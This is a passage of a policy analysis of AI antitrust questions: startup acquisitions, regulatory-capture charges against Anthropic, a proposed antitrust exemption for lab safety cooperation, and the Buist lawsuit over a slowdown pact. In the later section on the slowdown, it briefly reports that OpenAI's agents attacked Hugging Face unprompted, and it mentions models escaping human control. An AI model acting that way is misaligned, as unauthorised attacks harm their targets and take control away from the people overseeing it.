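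NetChoice uses Europe as a warning. It notes that American productivity has grown by 6% since 2019, against 0.6% in Europe, and partly blames the Digital Markets Act for the gap. But the largest platforms didn't have to comply with the act's main duties until March 2024, so it can't explain most of a difference that began in 2019.

### China's restraints on its own companies

China has restrained its technology companies more abruptly than the United States has. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In April 2021, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. That July, it blocked a merger of two Tencent-backed game-streaming companies and ordered Tencent to give up exclusive music rights. In October, it fined the food-delivery company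 Meituan 3.4 billion yuan. A 2022 amendment to China's Anti-Monopoly Law expressly forbade dominant companies from using data, algorithms or platform rules to abuse their position.

Alibaba still developed Qwen, one of the best-known families of open AI models, so heavy enforcement did not prevent a large platform from competing in AI. But the campaign extended the Communist Party's control over private companies and targeted older businesses such as shopping and food delivery. Officials eased it from 2022 as the economy weakened. The campaign contradicts the claim that Chinese companies face no equivalent restraint, but it does not show that enforcement made them more innovative.

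The campaign may also have hurt Chinese startups. *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (2024), by Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol and colleagues, found that venture investment and the creation of new companies fell in the affected industries after China issued antitrust guidelines for platforms in February 2021. That supports the warning that enforcement can discourage investors, though an American court case would be slower and easier to predict than China's campaign.

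### Why investors care about acquisitions

In their Little Tech agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz complain that regulators are "punitively blocking startups from being acquired". The economic argument behind this complaint is that most successful startups repay their investors through an acquisition rather than a stock-market listing. If regulators make acquisitions harder, the argument goes, investors will pay less for shares and some founders will never raise enough money to start.

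Antitrust enforcement could raise or lower the expected value of a startup. Suppose a startup has a 10% chance of selling itself to a large company for $300 million, a 2% chance of a stock-market listing at $2 billion, and otherwise ends up worthless. Its expected value is $30 million plus $40 million, or $70 million. If regulators block half of such sales, and the startup would then sell to a smaller buyer for $150 million, its expected value falls to $62.5 million. But if enforcement also stops large companies from shutting the startup out, and so raises its chance of a listing to 2.5%, its expected value rises to $72.5 million.

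There is evidence that easier takeovers attract investment. Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov (2017), in *Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity Around the World*, found that venture investment rose after countries passed laws that made takeovers easier and fell after American states made them harder. Those laws affected takeovers of all kinds, most of which would not raise antitrust concerns. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer (2022), in *Big Tech platform acquisitions of start-ups and venture capital funding for innovation*, found that acquisitions by the largest technology companies increased venture funding in the same industries in the United States and Europe, but only briefly.

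Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales found the opposite in *Kill Zone* (2020). After large purchases of software companies by Google and Facebook, venture investment in similar startups fell by over 40% within three years, and the number of deals fell by over 20%. They suggest that customers hesitate to try a new product if they expect a platform to buy it and absorb its best features. The startup then attracts fewer users, so the platform can buy it for less. The study covers only a handful of purchases, so it can't establish how often this happens.

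Some companies buy a future rival to shut it down. *Killer Acquisitions* (Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, 2021) examined more than 16,000 drug projects and estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions in its sample were of this kind. Such purchases seem rarer in technology, or at least harder to identify. *Mergers in the digital economy* (Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch, 2021) studied 175 acquisitions by five large American technology companies. The buyers discontinued most of the products, but the study found only one likely attempt to eliminate a competitor. In many of the other cases, the buyer probably wanted the startup's staff or technology.

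This evidence supports scrutiny of purchases of startups that could become the buyer's rivals, but not a general ban on large companies buying small ones. US practice is far from such a ban. The agencies opened in-depth investigations into about 2% of the mergers reported in fiscal 2023, and in 2024 companies generally did not have to report deals worth less than $119.5 million. Andreessen and Horowitz do not name a blocked deal, so their claim that regulators acted punitively is hard to judge.

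Two failed acquisitions had very different results. Adobe abandoned its $20 billion purchase of the design-software company Figma, one of Andreessen Horowitz's investments, after British and EU regulators objected in 2023. Figma listed its shares in July 2025 at a valuation of about $19 billion, and the price more than tripled on the first day before losing most of that gain. Amazon dropped its plan to buy iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, in January 2024 after the European Commission objected. iRobot went bankrupt in December 2025, with its Chinese manufacturer set to take it over. NetChoice's *At SOTU, America's Economic Leadership Is Powered by Innovation Over Intervention* presents iRobot as an American company that antitrust policy weakened to China's benefit. The sale might have saved iRobot, but the company was already losing business to Chinese competitors when Amazon made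 its offer.

Large companies can also pay a startup's investors without buying the startup. In August 2024, Google agreed to license technology from Character.AI, a chatbot company that Andreessen Horowitz had backed, and hired its founders. The deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, gave Character.AI's investors a return.

### Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator

Y Combinator, which invests small sums in many very young companies, also claims to defend Little Tech, but it supports stronger action against large platforms. In *The New Octopus*, Tan describes the testimony he gave to a Senate antitrust subcommittee in April 2025 as the firm's chief executive. He told the subcommittee that concentrated power in big tech had "severely limited innovation, harmed consumers, and restricted America's global competitiveness". Y Combinator has endorsed the American Innovation and Choice Online Act,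 as has Replit, a coding company that both Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz have funded.

Tan is mainly concerned with startups that cannot reach customers. One company he backed developed a tool to detect deepfake fraud but had to change its business after it failed to get the technical access it needed. Another, Beeper, tried to connect Android phones to Apple's iMessage service until Apple cut it off in December 2023. Tan writes that none of the startups in his examples was acquired, but Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, bought Beeper in April 2024.

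In a May 2025 brief in the Google search case, Y Combinator told the court that investors "hesitate to fund startups" that might compete with Google. As an investor, the firm knows firsthand how such decisions are made, but it would also benefit from cheaper access to platforms. The harm is hard to measure because there is little evidence of what unfunded startups might have become.

Tan's preferred remedies would do little to limit acquisitions. He wants large platforms to open their technical interfaces, work with competing services and stop favouring their own products. He would force a separation only if they refused for years. Andreessen and Horowitz want startups to remain free to sell themselves to large companies, but they too accuse incumbents of trying to "strangle startup competition in the cradle". A government could adopt Tan's remedies and still allow such sales, since the nine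 kinds of conduct that the American Innovation and Choice Online Act would prohibit do not include buying a startup.

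## The charge that incumbents use regulation to shut out rivals

Andreessen Horowitz's main explanation for monopoly is that established companies get the government to protect them. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that regulation serves the companies it governs rather than the public. The best-known version of the idea is in George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes or fix prices, and companies offer votes and money in return. A few companies that each stand to gain millions will organise to win such a favour, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars will not. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since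 its creation in 1938.

To show regulatory capture, a critic needs evidence that the regulated companies influenced the rule and that it serves them at the public's expense. Lobbying alone is not enough, because a company can lobby and fail, or win a rule that also helps the public. A rule can also burden small companies by accident. A requirement to hire an auditor, for example, costs a small company a larger share of its revenue, even if no large company asked for it.

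### The Little Tech argument

In their Little Tech agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz describe a startup that becomes dominant and then tries to shut out others by using its political influence to get laws passed that new companies cannot afford to obey. They say the result is "government-enforced monopolies and cartels". They see slow productivity growth since the 1970s, and high prices in health care, education and housing, as signs that this has already happened in much of the economy.

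These are weak signs of regulatory capture. Services that need many hours of skilled work become more expensive as wages rise elsewhere, with or without capture. Regulation does restrict housing, but existing homeowners often defend those rules more strongly than builders do. The agenda also names no AI startup that a safety rule had shut out. When it appeared in July 2024, few American rules on AI development were in force, so the argument about AI was mostly a prediction.

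In this argument, government is more to blame than market structure because the barrier is a law, and startups could enter if lawmakers repealed it. But Andreessen and Horowitz also list advantages that incumbents have without political help, such as brands, customers and money, and repeal would leave those in place. And if companies pay for political influence out of monopoly profits, reducing their market power should also reduce regulatory capture. Luigi Zingales, who co-wrote the "kill zone" study, argued in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) that economic and political power can reinforce each other, and he included stronger antitrust enforcement among the remedies.

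Antitrust law can only indirectly stop incumbents from using regulation to shut out rivals. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, companies generally don't violate the Sherman Act by jointly lobbying for a law that would hurt their rivals. A court could punish four labs for agreeing among themselves to limit training, but not for persuading Congress to impose the same limit on everyone.

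### What compliance costs small companies

The claim that rules favour large companies depends on compliance costs being fixed, whatever a company's size. Suppose a safety law cost every AI developer $5 million a year. A startup with $20 million in revenue would spend a quarter of it on compliance. Anthropic would spend less than 0.01%, based on annualised revenue of about $65 billion in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

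Some of the best evidence comes from the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Within a week of the law taking effect, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising.

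*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It found that GDPR drove out about a third of them and that launches of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared may have misused personal data, which the law was supposed to stop, so their exit was not necessarily a loss.

GDPR applies to companies of almost every size, whereas the main American laws on frontier AI exempt small developers. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about one twenty-fourth of the law's computing threshold to train Kimi K2 Thinking. A company can therefore come close to the frontier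 without crossing the threshold, and most startups, which build products on other companies' models, are far below it.

Such thresholds address much of the cost argument, but not all of it. A startup that wants to become a frontier lab will eventually cross the computing threshold, perhaps while it is still losing money. As chips improve, 10²⁶ operations will also become cheaper, so more companies will cross the threshold unless lawmakers raise it.

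Andreessen Horowitz makes a similar complaint about antitrust law itself. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. The firm's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) argues that large companies can pay lawyers to assess each project, while startups may have to abandon theirs. Its evidence is that large companies have kept cooperating, as when Microsoft adopted a Google standard for connecting AI agents. That does not show how many startups gave up a project, or whether they did so for legal reasons.

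### David Sacks and Dario Amodei

In August 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, repeated his charge that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture. He said the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, eliminating startups and open models as competitors. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said so.

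In a post on X answering Baker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while advantaging smaller competitors". Kahn reports that he pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Amodei also conceded that AI's computing needs tend to concentrate economic power, and said he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models.

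Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state motor vehicle offices known for long queues. He argued that models would have to wait for testing and approval, while China would not impose the same delay.

The exemptions are good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to overload small startups with paperwork. They are a weaker answer to Sacks's point about approval queues. If a government had to approve every frontier model before release, an established lab could keep selling its existing models while it waited, but a new lab might have nothing to sell. However, Sacks was attacking a licensing agency, whereas SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, not to get permission.

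Kahn defends regulation with the example of San Francisco's restaurants, which must follow many rules and still number more than 3,000. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. When only a few companies can afford to enter a market, losing one to a badly designed rule hurts competition more.

### Andreessen Horowitz's own requests

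Critics make the same charge against Andreessen Horowitz. Karpf (2024), in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, calls the programme a venture capitalist's wish list. He notes that the firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into one supporting the cryptocurrency industry, in which the firm invests. In his view, the firm opposes large technology companies only when they compete with its investments, and welcomes them as buyers.

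The venture capital firm a16z does ask for rules that would help it. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which it published in December 2025, proposes that Congress take the lead in regulating model development, that less powerful models be exempt from disclosure rules, and that a new national institute offer startups computing power and data. It also proposes opening government purchasing to startups. A single national standard would spare startups from following fifty sets of state rules, but it would also benefit OpenAI and xAI, in which a16z has invested.

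Stigler would have expected this from any organised industry. A request becomes capture only when a government grants it at the public's expense, and some of these requests would probably increase competition. Karpf goes too far when he writes that the agenda opposes an FTC that prevents outright fraud, at least as a description of the firm's later position. In its roadmap, the firm asks Congress to make sure consumer-protection and antitrust law apply to AI, and to give enforcers the money and staff to bring cases.

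In the roadmap, the firm also asks for "targeted exceptions" to antitrust law so that AI companies can share information about criminals who misuse their models. The firm and the frontier labs therefore agree that some cooperation on safety needs legal protection, but they differ over how far that protection should extend.

### The request for an antitrust exemption

In July 2026 U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would create an antitrust exemption for two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information and assistance about serious AI security risks, including theft by China, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and models that escape human control. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI, if reducing those risks was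 their only purpose and they first notified the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing. If sued, a company would have to prove its good faith and its purpose.

*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation. Its list of things companies could do includes sharing threat information but not agreeing to slow down. It also lists price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts as conduct that would stay illegal, but the bill expressly prohibits them only in the part on sharing information. Companies that agreed to a delay would still have to prove that its purpose was exclusively safety. That should rule out an ordinary price-fixing deal, but the bill leaves more for a court to decide than the summary suggests.

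The companies would have to give notice but would not need approval. The government would have to keep the notice secret, so startups might never learn that their largest rivals had agreed to delay a product. The bill also sets no time limit on a delay. Representative Bob Latta's version from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), contains a stronger check. It would withhold the exemption whenever the Justice Department or the FTC determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive.

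Google, which has belonged to both CCIA and NetChoice, supports the Senate bill. So do two other technology trade groups and the advocacy group Encode AI. Bills of this kind were already before Congress when Amodei published his essay on 12 September.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that summer a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He proposes three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what others did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledges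 that some forms of the second step are "legally challenging" and need government support. He adds that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab would not want to give up that advantage by slowing down alone, but an antitrust enforcer would worry that coordination removes the pressure from rivals that makes a market competitive.

On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

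Speaking on the same day as Lehane, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off", and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He thought they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he gave this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson's point is that the two requests are worse together. Rules can keep newcomers out, and an exemption can let incumbents stop competing with one another.

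Three days later, the four chatbot subscribers filed their suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement, which they describe as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite no internal documents. Stan reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's mention of a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as a sign of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, a position consistent with the legal protection for lobbying.

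The plaintiffs will first have difficulty showing that the labs made an agreement. A public agreement would still count, but four executives can endorse the same goal without committing their companies to anything. Lehane's statement shows that three of the labs were in contact, but it does not show that they had settled on a limit. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers received less than competition would have given them, which is hard unless they can point to a model that a lab delayed because of the deal.

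The Trump administration dismissed the labs' request as "moat-digging". In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes the phrase to the administration as a whole. It describes the request, which AI companies had taken to both Congress and federal regulators, as a bid for a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), critics on the other side of politics, call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

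By early December 2026 there were no reports of a vote on the Senate bill or of a ruling in *Buist*. The bill had gone to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also sought a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill and secured one at an earlier stage.

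In April, before the dispute, Andreessen Horowitz had told the agencies that safe harbours, categories of conduct that enforcers promise to treat as lawful, should cover the exchange of technical safety information. It said they should not cover companies with market power in highly concentrated industries, and that the exchange of plans for future output and innovation "should remain highly suspect". By that standard, labs could tell each other how criminals had bypassed a model's safeguards, but a plan to slow development together would get no protection. On this question the firm, which owns shares in two of the companies that the subscribers are suing, wants antitrust law to stay strict.

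### Whether safety can justify an agreement to slow down

Courts usually condemn a plain agreement between competitors to restrict output, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause might look like such an agreement. The risk depends on how the labs design the pause. If each lab decides for itself to pause after a failed safety test, there is no agreement to challenge. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, though one lab's failed test would still hold back the others. The features that would make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments and penalties for leaving, would also prove an agreement in court.

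Even if a court did weigh the reasons, it might not count safety among them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a rule that stopped its members from competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and that judges could not make an exception for every product that might be dangerous.

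The labs could argue that their case is different. The engineers' rule suppressed price competition on every project, however safe, whereas a pause might apply only to models that had failed a test for a specific danger. An engineer's client can also choose to pay more for safer work, but an AI disaster could harm people who have never bought an AI product. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had decided the question, with triple damages at stake.

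### Exemption, guidance or public rules

If Congress and the agencies do nothing, the labs can still pause individually, lobby for safety laws and exchange much technical information. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and several thought existing law was adequate. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But if the law stays as it is, cautious lawyers may also stop useful cooperation.

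More of the Chamber's experts wanted the agencies to issue guidance, which they can revise as the technology changes. A company can already ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan, but Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that an answer often takes months. Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it would not have prevented *Buist*.

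An exemption would bind the courts, which is why the labs would find it more useful and why nearly all the Chamber's experts opposed one. The Banks–Schiff bill would be harder to abuse if it required government approval for each delay, an expiry date and a public notice with sensitive details removed. Startups would also need a way to object. The existing forum for safety cooperation, the Frontier Model Forum, has Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members but no startups, according to Just Security.

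Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring every frontier developer to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and the law would also bind a lab that refused to join a voluntary pact. Legislators would set the limits in public, where startups could contest them. The law would solve the antitrust problem, but it risks the capture that Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz fear, in which incumbents shape the regulation. Even so, a public rule would give outsiders more chance to see and correct a bad limit than a private agreement with secret notice.

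### How to tell capture from concern about safety

An AI company can be sincere about a danger and also profit from the rule it proposes. It then fills both roles in the kind of alliance that the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers gained customers when legal shops closed.

A lab's conduct is better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. A lab that accepts burdens before its rivals do is more likely to be sincere. Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators counts in its favour, as does OpenAI's decision to pause some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, though both companies could bear these burdens and had reputations to protect. A lab would give stronger evidence by supporting limits that fall hardest on the leader while it is the leader, or by continuing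 to support them after it falls behind. Evidence of capture would include thresholds that fall just above a challenger's size, opposition to exemptions for smaller companies, or a preference for limits that freeze each lab's position.

If *Buist* survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand the labs' internal messages about the slowdown, which may show whether executives discussed its effect on competitors as well as on safety.
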